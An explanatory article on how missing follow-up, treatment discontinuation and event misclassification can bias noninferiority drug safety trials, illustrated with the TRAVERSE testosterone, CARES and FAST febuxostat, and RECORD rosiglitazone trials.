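Many patients stopped treatment in a recent safety trial that changed US drug labels. In 2015 the FDA required companies selling testosterone to test whether it raises the risk of heart disease. Lincoff, Bhasin and colleagues (2023) report the resulting trial, TRAVERSE, in *Cardiovascular Safety of Testosterone Replacement Therapy*. The trial enrolled 5,246 men aged 45 to 80 who had low testosterone, symptoms, and either heart disease or a high risk of it. They used a daily testosterone gel or a placebo gel. The margin was 1.5, and the planners needed 256 events for 90% power. The method used for the 611-event trial gives the same number.

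Cardiovascular death, a heart attack or a stroke occurred in 182 of 2,596 men on testosterone and 190 of 2,602 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.17, and the upper end was well below the noninferiority margin.

In Lincoff and colleagues' trial of testosterone gel, 61.4% of the testosterone group and 61.7% of the placebo group stopped treatment. The planners had assumed that 20% would stop in the first year and 10% in each later year, or about 35% after three years. The investigators acknowledge that adherence was lower than in most cardiovascular trials, though similar to that in other trials of treatments for symptoms, such as those for menopause, obesity and chronic pain. They add that when patients stop treatment, analyzing them by assigned group may bias the result toward noninferiority. Lincoff makes a similar point in Urology Times' *Testosterone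 therapy is noninferior to placebo when comparing cardiovascular adverse events*, where he says that two treatments look most alike when nobody takes either.

The dilution formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The share of men who stopped overstates the problem, because many stopped late. Men in the testosterone group used the gel for 67.5% of the potential treatment time, so *q* is about 0.325. With that much dilution, a true ratio of 1.5 would be measured as about 1.34, which is well outside the confidence interval.

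Running the formula backwards turns the upper bound of 1.17 into a bound for men who use the gel throughout:

| Assumption about the time off the gel | Upper bound for continuous use |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.17 |
| Average risk while off the gel, no testosterone use in the placebo group | 1.25 |
| The same, but the placebo group spends 10% of the time on testosterone | 1.30 |
| 1.2 times the average risk while off the gel, no testosterone use in the placebo group | 1.28 |
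| Twice the average risk while off the gel, no testosterone use in the placebo group | 1.49 |

Only the last row comes close to the margin. Crossover alone could bring the bound to 1.5 only if the placebo group spent about 29% of the time on testosterone, nearly all the time they were off the placebo gel.

The trial's data suggest that the men who stopped were not at twice the average risk. Based on the number of men still under observation at each six-month point, about 14% or 15% of follow-up fell more than a year after the last dose. Of the 372 events, 66 (18%) happened in that time, so the risk was about 1.2 times the average. This estimate leaves out the first year after stopping, when men who had stopped because they were becoming ill might have had their events.

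Lincoff and colleagues had planned for dilution by also counting only events up to 365 days after the last dose. They kept the trial going until at least 256 events met this narrower definition, and 306 did. Of these, 154 were in the testosterone group and 152 in the placebo group, for a ratio of 1.02 and an interval from 0.81 to 1.27. The ratio was higher than when all events were counted because the 66 events left out included 28 in the testosterone group and 38 in the placebo group. Chance could easily produce that gap, though the ratio would also rise if time off the gel had hidden some harm. The results were similar with a 30-day cut-off.

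The trial also found differences in other outcomes, so the men clearly used enough gel for it to have some effect. Systolic blood pressure rose by 0.3 mmHg on testosterone and fell by 1.5 on placebo. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, occurred in 3.5% of men on testosterone and 2.4% on placebo, acute kidney injury in 2.3% and 1.5%, and a blood clot in the lung in 0.9% and 0.5%. In *Cardiovascular Safety of Testosterone-Replacement Therapy*, a letter to the journal, Huang, Shen and Zhou (2023) pointed out that atrial fibrillation is itself a risk factor for cardiovascular events. Some of these differences may be chance, since the investigators compared many kinds of adverse event. If the difference in atrial fibrillation is real, dilution has shrunk it too, and the formula would put the ratio for continuous use at about 1.7 instead of the observed 1.4.

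### Criticism of TRAVERSE and the label change

In *FDA Recklessly Removes Boxed Warning for Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2025), the consumer group Public Citizen criticized the trial's conduct because only 39% of participants kept using their gel. It also argued that the treatment was too weak, because blood testosterone stayed around 350 ng/dl, near the bottom of the normal range and lower than doctors usually aim for.

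The calculations above answer much of the first complaint, but the second is harder to answer because counting only events during use doesn't show what a higher dose would have done. In the testosterone group, the median level rose by 148 ng/dl at 12 months, from about 227. Nurses took the samples about 24 hours after a dose, so these figures may understate the average over the day. The protocol also took men off the gel if, even at the lowest dose, their testosterone exceeded 750 ng/dl or red cells made up more than 54% of their blood. Thickening the blood is one way testosterone might cause clots, so the trial removed some of the men most likely to be harmed.

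Tienforti, Terrana and colleagues (2026), in *Testosterone replacement therapy and cardiovascular safety in older men*, see the moderate dosing as a strength because it matches careful medical practice. They note that an earlier trial, stopped early because of excess cardiovascular events, had raised testosterone above the normal range. Both positions can be right, since TRAVERSE may be good evidence about carefully monitored gel but weak evidence about injections, which Public Citizen says raise the red cell count more.

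A critique published by the Brazilian Society of Cardiology in 2024, also titled *Cardiovascular Safety of Testosterone-Replacement Therapy*, objects to the margin because cardiology trials typically use about 1.3. It also argues that the main outcome should have included heart failure, blocked arteries that needed treatment, and blood clots. It concludes that with these changes testosterone would most likely have proved inferior.

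The published figures don't support that conclusion. The upper bounds of 1.17 and 1.27 are both below 1.3. Adding procedures to reopen blocked heart arteries gave a ratio of 1.02, with an upper bound of 1.21. Even if every case of heart failure and every clot in a vein is added as a new event, the totals are 368 against 344, which puts the upper bound at roughly 1.24. This count is crude because some men had more than one kind of event, but the upper bound is still somewhat below 1.3.

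In its February 2025 notice, *FDA issues class-wide labeling changes for testosterone products*, the FDA recommended removing the language about cardiovascular risk from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. The change covered all testosterone products, including the injections and pills that TRAVERSE didn't test. The agency required warnings about raised blood pressure, based on other studies, and kept the statement limiting use in men whose testosterone has fallen with age. HealthDay's *Testosterone Therapy Labels And Limits May Change Under FDA Proposal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA asked companies to drop that limitation too, partly because of TRAVERSE.

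For three kinds of event, TRAVERSE ruled out an increase of more than 17% when men were compared by assigned group, or more than 27% when only events within a year of the last dose counted. The 2025 notice says the trial concluded that there was no increase in the risk of adverse cardiovascular outcomes, which is stronger than the data allow. The trial provides less evidence about harm that develops slowly. The men used their gel for only 22 months on average, and Tienforti and colleagues warn that the follow-up may have been too short to detect late effects.

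## Patients who leave before the trial ends

Many men in TRAVERSE who stopped using their gel stayed under observation, so the investigators could still count their heart attacks and strokes. When a patient withdraws consent, moves away or stops answering the phone, the investigators don't know whether he had a heart attack or stroke after the last contact.

The usual analysis counts patients who leave early as at risk until their last contact and then drops them, which statisticians call censoring. This assumes that their later risk was the same as that of patients in their group who stayed. If that assumption is wrong enough, the trial's result cannot be trusted.

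### When leaving has nothing to do with risk

Suppose patients leave only because they change jobs or move house, and a fifth of the events in each group go unrecorded. The 611-event trial then records about 489, but the expected ratio doesn't change because both groups lose the same share of events. As in any trial with too few events, a harmless drug passes less often (83% of the time instead of 90%), and the false-pass rate stays at 2.5%.

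### When patients at higher risk leave

Censoring is informative when patients leave for reasons linked to their risk of the event. Heart attacks often follow weeks of chest pain or breathlessness. Some patients with these symptoms will blame the study medicine, leave the trial and then have a heart attack that the investigators don't record.

In a trial of a drug that raises the risk of an event by 30%, complete follow-up might find 345 events on the drug and 266 on placebo. If a fifth of the patients who would have had an event leave each group before it happens, the trial records 276 events on the drug and 213 on placebo. The ratio is still about 1.30 because both groups lost the same share of events.

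Now suppose the drug also causes palpitations, so patients taking it are quicker to suspect it. In the drug group, 20% of the patients who would have had an event leave before it happens, compared with 5% in the placebo group. The trial records 276 events on the drug and 253 on placebo, a ratio of 1.09 with an upper confidence bound of 1.294, so the drug passes. It would pass about half of such trials instead of 2.5%. Only 82 departures, in a trial with thousands of patients, cause this change.

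Dropout can also make a harmless drug look harmful. Suppose the drug is harmless and relieves a painful condition, and the sickest placebo patients leave because they feel no better. If 20% of the placebo patients who would have had an event leave before it happens, compared with 5% in the drug group, the expected ratio is 1.19, and the drug passes only 18% of the time.

Similar dropout rates in the two groups give little reassurance that the comparison is unbiased. If 15% of each group leave, but those leaving the drug group have chest pain and those leaving the placebo group have lost interest, the ratio of event rates is still biased.

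### How many unseen events would undo a pass

In a tipping-point analysis, investigators calculate how many missing events it would take to change the trial's conclusion, then judge whether that many is plausible.

Suppose the invented trial ends with 305 events on the drug and 306 on placebo. The upper bound is 1.17, so the drug passes comfortably. If we add 35 events to the drug group and none to the placebo group, the drug still passes, but adding 36 raises the upper bound to 1.30 and it fails.

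Whether 36 is a lot depends on how much follow-up is missing. The trial observed about 10,000 patient-years in each group, with about 3 events per 100. If another 1,000 patient-years went unobserved in each group, 36 events would be a rate of 3.6 per 100, close to the observed rate. This assumes that the lost placebo patients had no heart attacks. A fairer calculation would give them the ordinary rate of 3 per 100, then work out how much higher the rate must have been among the lost patients on the drug.

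| Unobserved patient-years in each group | Events among lost placebo patients | Events among lost drug patients that undo the pass | Rate needed on the drug, per 100 patient-years | Ratio to the lost placebo patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 54 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 73 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 109 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 218 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

If little follow-up is missing, the lost patients on the drug would need several times the risk of the lost placebo patients to hide the drug's harm. A drug that raises risk by 30% could not cause that difference by itself, but selective departure could. In the palpitations example, the lost patients had 69 events on the drug and 13 on placebo, a ratio above five. A reviewer would want to see the recorded reasons for leaving. If a third of the follow-up is missing, as in the last row, a ratio of 1.5 is enough, which is much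 more plausible.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Another approach, called imputation, is to fill in the missing outcomes. In multiple imputation, a computer draws each missing outcome at random from a statistical model, repeats this to make many completed datasets, and combines their results, so that the confidence interval reflects the uncertainty about the missing outcomes. The result depends on what the model's estimate of the missing patients' risk is based on.

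If the event rate used to impute outcomes for patients who left comes from patients in the same group who stayed, imputation makes the same assumption as censoring, namely that patients who left had the same risk as those who stayed. A drug will still look too safe if it makes patients leave the trial just before it harms them.

Reference-based imputation typically fills in missing outcomes in both groups using the control group's risk, which pulls the relative risk toward one. If the true relative risk is 1.3 and a fifth of the follow-up is missing from each group, the relative risk after imputation is 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 1, or 1.24. The relative risk shrinks by the same amount when a fifth of the drug group never take the drug, which raised the false-pass rate to about 8%. Because this shrinkage favours a drug that is worse than its comparator, the European Medicines Agency says that these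 methods should typically not be the primary analysis of a noninferiority comparison.

A third source is patients in the same group who stopped the drug but stayed under observation. The agency accepts this approach in trials that aim to measure the effect of assigning a treatment, whatever patients go on to take. The approach requires enough such patients, and it can mislead if people left the two groups for different reasons. Patients who stop the drug but remain in contact may also differ from those who are lost to follow-up.

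Analysts can also assume a pessimistic risk for the lost patients on the drug, which is close to a tipping-point analysis. *A Conservative Approach for Analysis of Noninferiority Trials With Missing Data* compared several methods in simulated trials where patients stopped complying because their treatment wasn't working. Multiple imputation did best when its model included data on each patient's noncompliance. A version that also assumed the missing outcomes differed from the observed ones was unbiased, kept the false-pass rate low and had reasonable power. However, the simulated trials measured patients repeatedly, which gives a model more data than a single event such as a heart attack, and the method works only if investigators recorded noncompliance.

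The European Medicines Agency's draft says that the method of analysis "cannot compensate for poor trial conduct" and should not encourage it. Every method here replaces missing data with an assumption, which affects the result more as more data are missing.

### The CARES trial of febuxostat

CARES, a trial comparing the gout drugs febuxostat and allopurinol, had very large gaps in its follow-up data. Gout is a painful arthritis caused by a build-up of uric acid, and both drugs lower uric acid by blocking the same enzyme. Early trials suggested slightly more cardiovascular events on febuxostat, so the FDA required its maker, Takeda, to compare the two drugs in patients who had both gout and cardiovascular disease. White (2018) reports the results for 6,190 patients in North America. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

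Of these patients, 56.6% stopped their assigned drug early and 45.0% did not complete follow-up. Rates of incomplete follow-up were nearly the same in both groups, at 45.0% on febuxostat and 44.9% on allopurinol.

The main outcome was cardiovascular death, a nonfatal heart attack, a nonfatal stroke or urgent surgery to restore blood flow to the heart. It occurred in 335 patients on febuxostat and 321 on allopurinol, a hazard ratio of 1.03. The upper bound of the 97% confidence interval was 1.23, below the margin of 1.3, so febuxostat met the criterion for noninferiority. The interval was slightly wider than usual because the investigators had looked at the data three times during the trial.

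More patients died on febuxostat than on allopurinol, both from cardiovascular causes (134 against 100; hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.73) and from any cause (243 against 199; hazard ratio 1.22). Of the 34 extra cardiovascular deaths, 27 were sudden cardiac deaths. Patients on febuxostat had fewer nonfatal heart attacks (111 against 118) and fewer urgent procedures (49 against 56), which partly offset the extra deaths in the combined outcome.

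At the trial's third interim look, in April 2016, the ratio for the main outcome was 0.99 and the upper bound was 1.23, so the protocol called for stopping and declaring noninferiority. But the monitoring board noticed that the ratio for death differed between the analysis of all patients as assigned and the analysis of events during treatment, and it recommended continuing to the planned 624 events.

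The death results are weaker evidence than the main result in one respect, because the investigators examined several secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. A difference as large as the one in cardiovascular deaths (P = 0.03) will sometimes occur by chance. Takeda also stressed in its *Briefing Document for the Joint Meeting of the Arthritis Advisory Committee* (2019) that it could find no biological explanation for the difference. But death is the outcome patients care about most, and it is much harder to misclassify than a mild heart attack.

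### What the missing patients could have changed

When an FDA panel discussed CARES in January 2019, the cardiologist Michael Gibson objected that missing data on this scale pushes a trial toward a finding of noninferiority, according to TCTMD's *Febuxostat Emerges Relatively Unscathed After FDA Advisory Committee Review*. White's paper says, more cautiously, that stopping treatment biases the comparison toward no difference, but that the effect of losing patients is harder to predict because they may not have left at random. In its defence, the paper notes that equal numbers were lost and that the patients who left were similar at the start of the trial to those who stayed, though this doesn't show what happened to patients in the month before they left.

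Other data suggest that a lot was happening. The same TCTMD article gives event rates per 100 patient-years:

| Period | Febuxostat | Allopurinol |
|---|---|---|
| While taking the drug | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 to 30 days after stopping | 55.6 | 42.2 |
| More than 30 days after stopping | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Ghang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Increased risk of cardiovascular events and death in the initial phase*, reanalysed the patient data and considered two explanations for the jump in risk after stopping treatment. One is the "sick-stopper" effect, in which patients stop because they are already becoming ill. The other, which the researchers favour, is that uric acid rebounds within weeks of stopping and causes inflammation in the arteries. To check for the sick-stopper effect, they excluded patients with any abnormal clinical or vital signs at study visits. The risk in the first month after stopping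 was still about five times the risk during treatment. But visits were up to six months apart, so patients with normal readings could have become ill between them, and the test doesn't rule out the sick-stopper effect.

For the missing data, the event rates matter more than which of these explanations is right. Patients who had stopped the drug but were still being followed had about twice the event rate of patients taking it. Many of those who left the trial had presumably stopped the drug too, so it is hard to justify assuming they had the same risk as those who stayed.

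Takeda presented its own tipping-point calculation to the panel. TCTMD reports that the company treated about a third of the patients as missing and estimated that complete follow-up would have found events in 6.5% of them. On those figures, the missing patients on febuxostat would have needed 1.65 times the risk of those on allopurinol to reverse the finding of noninferiority. A statistician speaking for the company called that difference in risk unlikely.

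The assumed 6.5% looks low. Because so many patients had disappeared, the investigators hired a search company, which found 199 further deaths. If all 199 were among the missing third of the trial (about 2,060 patients), nearly 10% of the missing patients had died. The patients under observation had about three first cardiovascular events for every two deaths (656 against 442). The same proportion among the missing patients would give about 300 unseen events, or 14% of those patients. With that many events, a ratio of about 1.4 would be enough to reverse the finding of noninferiority.

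This estimate is rough, and some of the traced deaths may have fallen outside the period that Takeda's calculation covered. There is also evidence against a ratio as high as 1.4 among the lost patients, since White reports that death rates after stopping were similar in the two groups when the traced deaths were included. The drug probably still passes the noninferiority test on the main outcome, but by less than Takeda's figure implies. The search could find deaths but would not be expected to find nonfatal heart attacks and strokes, so the data on the main outcome remained incomplete.

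### What tracing did to the death result

The main analysis had missed all 199 traced deaths, which make up 31% of the deaths now known. When the investigators added them, deaths from any cause were no longer significantly higher on febuxostat, according to MDedge, a medical news service.

Suppose, for illustration, that the traced deaths were split evenly between the groups. The totals would be about 342 and 299, a ratio of 1.14 with an interval from 0.98 to 1.34. The difference would no longer be significant, but febuxostat would still have about 44 more deaths, and the interval would still include an increase of a third. The traced patients had probably stopped their drug long before they died, so counting their deaths removes possible bias from missing data but also dilutes any difference between the drugs.

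Informative censoring could also explain part of the difference in deaths. If patients on allopurinol who were about to die left the trial more often than those on febuxostat, the original count would have missed more of the deaths on allopurinol and made febuxostat look worse than it is.

The panel voted 19 to 2, with one abstention, that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for some patients. PMDA's *Report on Investigation Results* (2019), from the Japanese drug regulator, records that in February 2019 the FDA added a boxed warning about cardiovascular death and restricted febuxostat to certain patients for whom allopurinol doesn't work or who can't tolerate it. A boxed warning is the agency's strongest, and febuxostat received it even though it had met its margin. The FDA cited 26 deaths per 1,000 patients treated for a year on febuxostat and 22 on allopurinol. With about 17,500 patient-years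 in the trial, those rates fit the 442 deaths known before the search, not the full 641.

### The FAST trial

European regulators had required FAST, a second trial of the same two drugs, which reported in 2020. It randomised 6,128 patients with gout who were already on a well-adjusted dose of allopurinol to continue it or switch to febuxostat. *Cardiovascular safety of febuxostat and allopurinol in patients with gout*, a meta-analysis of the two trials, gives a median follow-up of 1,467 days in FAST, compared with a little under 1,000 in CARES.

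*Urate-lowering therapy in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy*, a 2026 review, reports a hazard ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.70 to 1.03) for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, with the upper bound far below 1.3. It also reports no excess mortality on febuxostat.

FAST lost far fewer patients. Its investigators followed them through linked health records, as Ghang and colleagues describe, so they could count hospital admissions and deaths even among patients who stopped attending. Although 32.4% of patients on febuxostat and 16.5% of those on allopurinol stopped taking their drug, the investigators could still follow them.

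There are several ways to explain why the two trials disagree:

- **Missing data in CARES.** The extra deaths may reflect who disappeared and who didn't. The fading of the difference after tracing supports this, although dilution would also make it fade.
- **Chance.** A true ratio near 1 for cardiovascular death would produce an interval like the one in CARES only occasionally, but the investigators tested several outcomes.
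- **Different patients.** Everyone in CARES had cardiovascular disease, and fewer did in FAST. Febuxostat might harm only damaged hearts. *Febuxostat Versus Allopurinol Use in Gout Patients* reports that FAST found no significant difference among patients resembling those in CARES, which counts against this, though a subgroup has fewer events and could miss a moderate effect.
- **Different conduct.** Patients and doctors in FAST knew which drug each patient was taking, and its main analysis covered events during treatment. If patients switched to febuxostat stopped it when they began to feel ill, that analysis would make the drug look safer.

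Studies of ordinary prescriptions don't settle the matter. PMDA summarises an American study of about 100,000 older patients that found a ratio of 1.01 for heart attack or stroke, comparing febuxostat with allopurinol. An Austrian study, *Cardiovascular risk and mortality in patients with hyperuricemia*, found substantially more deaths on febuxostat. Doctors often give febuxostat to people who can't take allopurinol, including some with kidney disease, so the two groups may differ in ways that researchers can't fully correct for.

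FAST is the stronger evidence on mortality because it recorded what happened to many more of its patients. CARES is the more direct test for people with established heart disease, but it is not firm evidence of either harm or safety.

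## Events that are missed or wrongly counted

Even when investigators can follow every patient, doctors have to decide whether a night of chest pain was a heart attack. They rely on blood tests, heart tracings and hospital notes, some of which may be missing. They sometimes overlook a real event or count one that never happened, and these two mistakes affect the hazard ratio very differently.

### Sensitivity and specificity

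Sensitivity is the share of patients with an event whom the trial records as having one. Specificity is the share of patients without an event whom the trial records as event-free. If *p* is a group's true risk of an event, the risk that the trial observes is:

observed risk = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

A group's observed risk includes the real events that the trial counts and the false events it records among patients who had no event. The observed risk ratio is the drug group's observed risk divided by the placebo group's, and it is close to the hazard ratio when events are rare.

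The table applies the formula to a trial in which 3.9% of patients on the drug and 3.0% on placebo really have an event, a ratio of 1.3.

| Real events counted | Event-free patients wrongly counted | Observed risk on the drug | Observed risk on placebo | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 3.90% | 3.00% | 1.30 |
| 80% | None | 3.12% | 2.40% | 1.30 |
| 50% | None | 1.95% | 1.50% | 1.30 |
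| 100% | 0.2% | 4.09% | 3.19% | 1.28 |
| 100% | 1% | 4.86% | 3.97% | 1.22 |
| 80% | 1% | 4.08% | 3.37% | 1.21 |
| 100% | 3% | 6.78% | 5.91% | 1.15 |

Missing a fifth of the events multiplies both risks by 0.8, so their ratio stays at 1.3, just as it does when patients leave for reasons unrelated to their risk. The only effect is a slightly wider confidence interval, 1.09 to 1.55 instead of 1.11 to 1.52. A trial that runs until it has counted 611 events keeps the narrower interval but takes about 25% longer.

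False events add nearly the same amount to both groups' risks. In the row with 1% wrongly counted, they add 0.96 percentage points to the drug group's risk and 0.97 to the placebo group's. The gap between the groups stays at about 0.9 points, but both risks are larger, so their ratio falls.

If 3 of every 100 placebo patients have a real event, a specificity of 99% produces almost one false event for every three real ones, because 1% of the other 97 patients are wrongly counted as having an event. About 24% of the placebo group's counted events are then false, and the trial underestimates the drug's relative excess risk by about a quarter. If the trial stops at 611 counted events, a drug with a true ratio of 1.3 passes about 11% of the time. If the trial runs for the planned time, it counts about 782 events, the confidence interval narrows, and the false-pass rate is about 13%.

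Missed events shrink the measured difference between groups when a trial reports its result in percentage points, as many antibiotic trials do. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) shows that errors at the same rate in both groups multiply the true difference by 1 − φ − θ, where φ is the false-positive rate (one minus the specificity) and θ is the false-negative rate (one minus the sensitivity). If both rates are 15%, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 14. In the pneumonia trial with failure rates of 40% and 50% and a margin of 10 points, missing a fifth of the failures in each group would reduce the difference to 8 points and raise the false-pass rate to about 10%. It would not change the risk ratio.

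### Real events that the drug cannot cause

Counting events that the drug could not have caused can dilute the result, even if the events are genuine. Mo and colleagues give the example of a trial comparing drugs for abnormal heart rhythms in intensive care, where the outcome is death within 30 days. Many of these patients die of sepsis or of shock from blood loss, whichever drug they take.

If *s* is the share of the control group's events that the drug can affect, and *h* is the ratio for those events, the ratio for all events together is:

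measured ratio = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*)

If *h* is 1.3 and half the events are unrelated to the drug, the measured ratio is 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5, or 1.15. If three-quarters are unrelated, it is about 1.08. At a ratio of 1.15, the drug passes about a third of the time in the 611-event trial, although it harms just as many patients as before. For example, if 3.9% of the drug group and 3.0% of the comparison group have a related event, and a further 3% of each group have an unrelated one, the drug still causes 9 extra events per thousand patients.

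Checking these events more carefully cannot help, because the investigators recorded them correctly. The remedy is a narrower outcome, but planners have reasons to resist it. A trial reaches 611 events sooner if it counts unrelated ones. A narrower outcome also requires more judgement, because someone has to decide why each patient died. Using death from any cause avoids that decision, but it also counts deaths from cancer and road accidents.

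### Errors that depend on the assigned group

The formulas so far assume that mistakes are equally common in both groups. This is reasonable if the people who report and judge events don't know which treatment a patient is taking, which is the purpose of blinding. In an open-label trial, patients and doctors do know, so their mistakes can differ between the groups.

Missing a larger share of events in one group than in the other distorts the ratio in the same way as uneven dropout. If doctors trust a drug that raises the risk by 30%, and overlook 15% of the events in its group but only 5% on placebo, the expected ratio falls to 1.16 and the drug passes the 611-event trial about 28% of the time. If they distrust a harmless drug, and overlook 5% of the events in its group but 15% on placebo, the expected ratio rises to 1.12 and the drug passes only 46% of the time.

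When events are rare, false events distort the risk ratio far more if they occur in only one group. If doctors wrongly count an event in 1% of event-free patients on a harmless drug, and in none on placebo, the observed risk ratio is 1.32. If they make the same mistake only in the placebo group, a drug that raises the risk by 30% has an observed ratio of 0.98.

In its 2016 guidance on effectiveness trials, the FDA says quality matters even more in an open-label trial, because it may be very difficult to prove afterwards that investigators assessed outcomes without bias.

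The usual safeguard is adjudication, in which a committee of specialists who don't know the assigned treatment judges each event from the records. In stroke trials, according to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, doctors at each hospital normally assess the patient first and then send scans, video or other records to the committee, whose assessment usually replaces theirs.

Most committees review only the events that local doctors suspect. Kahan and colleagues advise against this because it typically increases bias unless the threshold for sending a case is extremely low. The trial counts an event only if both the local doctor and the committee accept it, so the committee can remove false events but cannot recover missed ones. However, Kahan and colleagues measure bias in the percentage-point difference between groups. Events missed equally often in both groups do not bias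 a hazard ratio, so the committee's removal of false events is valuable when the trial uses that measure. If local doctors report a false event in 1% of event-free patients and the committee rejects nine out of ten of these, the observed hazard ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.29, even if the committee also rejects a tenth of the real events.

Letting doctors choose which cases the committee sees is riskier in an open-label trial, because they know which treatment each patient received. ENOS, a stroke trial, worked this way. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* examined nearly 1,500 of its serious adverse events and noted that adjudication could only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Investigators might have reported events selectively, and the committee would never have seen the events they left out.

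### Comparisons of local doctors and blinded committees

Many trials keep both sets of verdicts, so researchers can check whether adjudication changes the result, and on average it doesn't. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, a reanalysis of a stroke-prevention trial, cites a 2016 Cochrane review of 47 randomised trials. The review divided the odds ratio from one set of assessors by the odds ratio from the other. The combined value was 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04, where 1 means that the assessors agreed. A smaller analysis of ten cardiovascular trials also found no improvement from adjudication.

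This is decent evidence that local doctors don't usually add enough false events to dilute a result badly. Removing the false events in the earlier example moves the ratio from 1.22 to about 1.30, a 6% change, which is larger than the average change the Cochrane interval allows. But an average near zero can also result from changes in opposite directions that cancel out, and if the treatment has little effect, there is little difference for false events to shrink. The comparison also cannot detect events that neither assessor saw.

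Adjudication may matter more in open-label trials. According to the same reanalysis, several recent meta-analyses suggest that adjudicators are most useful when local investigators know the treatment and the risk of misclassification is high. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local investigators slightly overestimated the hazard ratio for progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) compared with central reviewers, but not the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Only about half of the reports that claimed to use both local and central assessors gave both results, so the difference in the other half is unknown.

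### The RECORD trial of rosiglitazone

RECORD tested the heart safety of rosiglitazone, the diabetes drug whose pooled trials had suggested a 43% increase in heart attacks. European regulators required the trial when they approved the drug in 2000, and its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), funded it. One group took rosiglitazone with metformin or a sulfonylurea, and the other took metformin with a sulfonylurea. The trial was open-label and ran at 338 centres, according to Healio (2009).

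The main outcome was death or hospital admission from a cardiovascular cause. It occurred in 321 of 2,220 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 of 2,227 in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.99 with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16. The upper limit was below the noninferiority margin of 1.20, so rosiglitazone was judged noninferior. Philip Home, who chaired the steering committee, told reporters that the drug would also meet the FDA's current criteria for diabetes drugs.

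The main outcome was broad. Only about half of the 644 patients with an event had died of a cardiovascular or unknown cause or had a heart attack or stroke, and the rest had been admitted to hospital for something else, such as heart failure. Only 120 patients had a heart attack, 64 on rosiglitazone and 56 in the control group. If the drug really raised the risk of heart attack by 43% and had no other effect, the ratio for the main outcome would be only about 1.07, because heart attacks made up about 17% of the control group's events. The drug would then pass a trial of this size roughly 29% of the time. In fact, rosiglitazone increased heart failure, which should have raised the ratio, but the rosiglitazone group had fewer strokes (46 against 63), which lowered it.

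The trial also passed by only a small number of events. About 13 more on rosiglitazone, with none added to the control group, would have raised the upper bound to 1.20.

### Marciniak's review of the case files

In October 2009 Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer at the FDA, began to review the cardiovascular events in the RECORD trial. The FDA requires companies to submit each patient's file as well as statistical summaries, while European regulators work mainly from summaries and ask for more if they see a need. In RECORD, most patients' files ran to several hundred pages. Cohen (2010) describes Marciniak's findings in *Rosiglitazone*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ.

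Marciniak read 549 of the files, 278 from the rosiglitazone group and 271 from the control group. He chose 100 at random, and the rest had been disputed during adjudication. He counted 70 serious problems, which favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. They included missed events, too little information about some patients, and poor handling of data. In eight cases, all in the rosiglitazone group, a possible event never reached the committee. He also objected that the trial was open-label, and wrote that the FDA would have judged the protocol unacceptable if the agency had reviewed it beforehand.

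He calculated that about 15 more heart attacks on rosiglitazone would raise the relative risk to 1.4 and make it statistically significant. The ratio is right, since 79 heart attacks against 56 gives 1.41, but it is unclear whether 15 were missing. Most of the 549 files came from disputed cases, where problems should be more common than in the trial as a whole, so the 70 problems found in them can't be scaled up to all 4,447 patients. The imbalance is harder to dismiss, because ordinary carelessness should favour each group about equally often. But the finding of an imbalance rests on one reviewer's judgement of which problems were serious and which group they favoured.

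GSK replied that an FDA inspection had found no systemic problem that would undermine the data. The European regulator, which had accepted the trial's results in 2009, acknowledged to Cohen that RECORD had a low event rate for high-risk patients, a high loss to follow-up and an open-label design. FDA staff were divided, and Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) traces part of the disagreement to different views of how far the agency's reviewers should analyse the data themselves.

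Rosiglitazone left the market in Europe, India, New Zealand and South Africa in 2010 and 2011, according to *Diabetes treatments and risk of heart failure*. It remained available in the United States under tight restrictions, and the FDA required GSK to pay for an independent re-adjudication.

### The Duke re-adjudication

The Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group, reevaluated the trial's events, as Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) report in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. The original committee had reviewed only deaths and hospital admissions. Duke's team used a program to search the whole database for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke, and staff also read the case forms, including the free-text notes. They found 2,101 suspected heart attacks, 496 suspected strokes and 314 deaths. After the team removed duplicates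 and false leads, two doctors who didn't know which treatment the patient had received judged each case independently, and a larger panel settled disagreements.

| Outcome | Original events (rosiglitazone, control) | Original ratio | Duke's events (rosiglitazone, control) | Duke's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 154, 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181, 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
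| Heart attack | 64, 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68, 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46, 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50, 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death | 60, 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88, 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Death from any cause | 136, 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139, 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

The count of heart attacks rose by four in each group, so the ratio hardly changed. Marciniak's hypothetical 15 extra heart attacks on rosiglitazone were not in GSK's database. When Duke's doctors applied newer FDA definitions, which don't require a hospital admission, they found 14 more heart attacks and 4 more strokes, and the ratio for the combined outcome was 0.97. Adding events that had been missed in both groups changed the ratio little, as expected from the formula.

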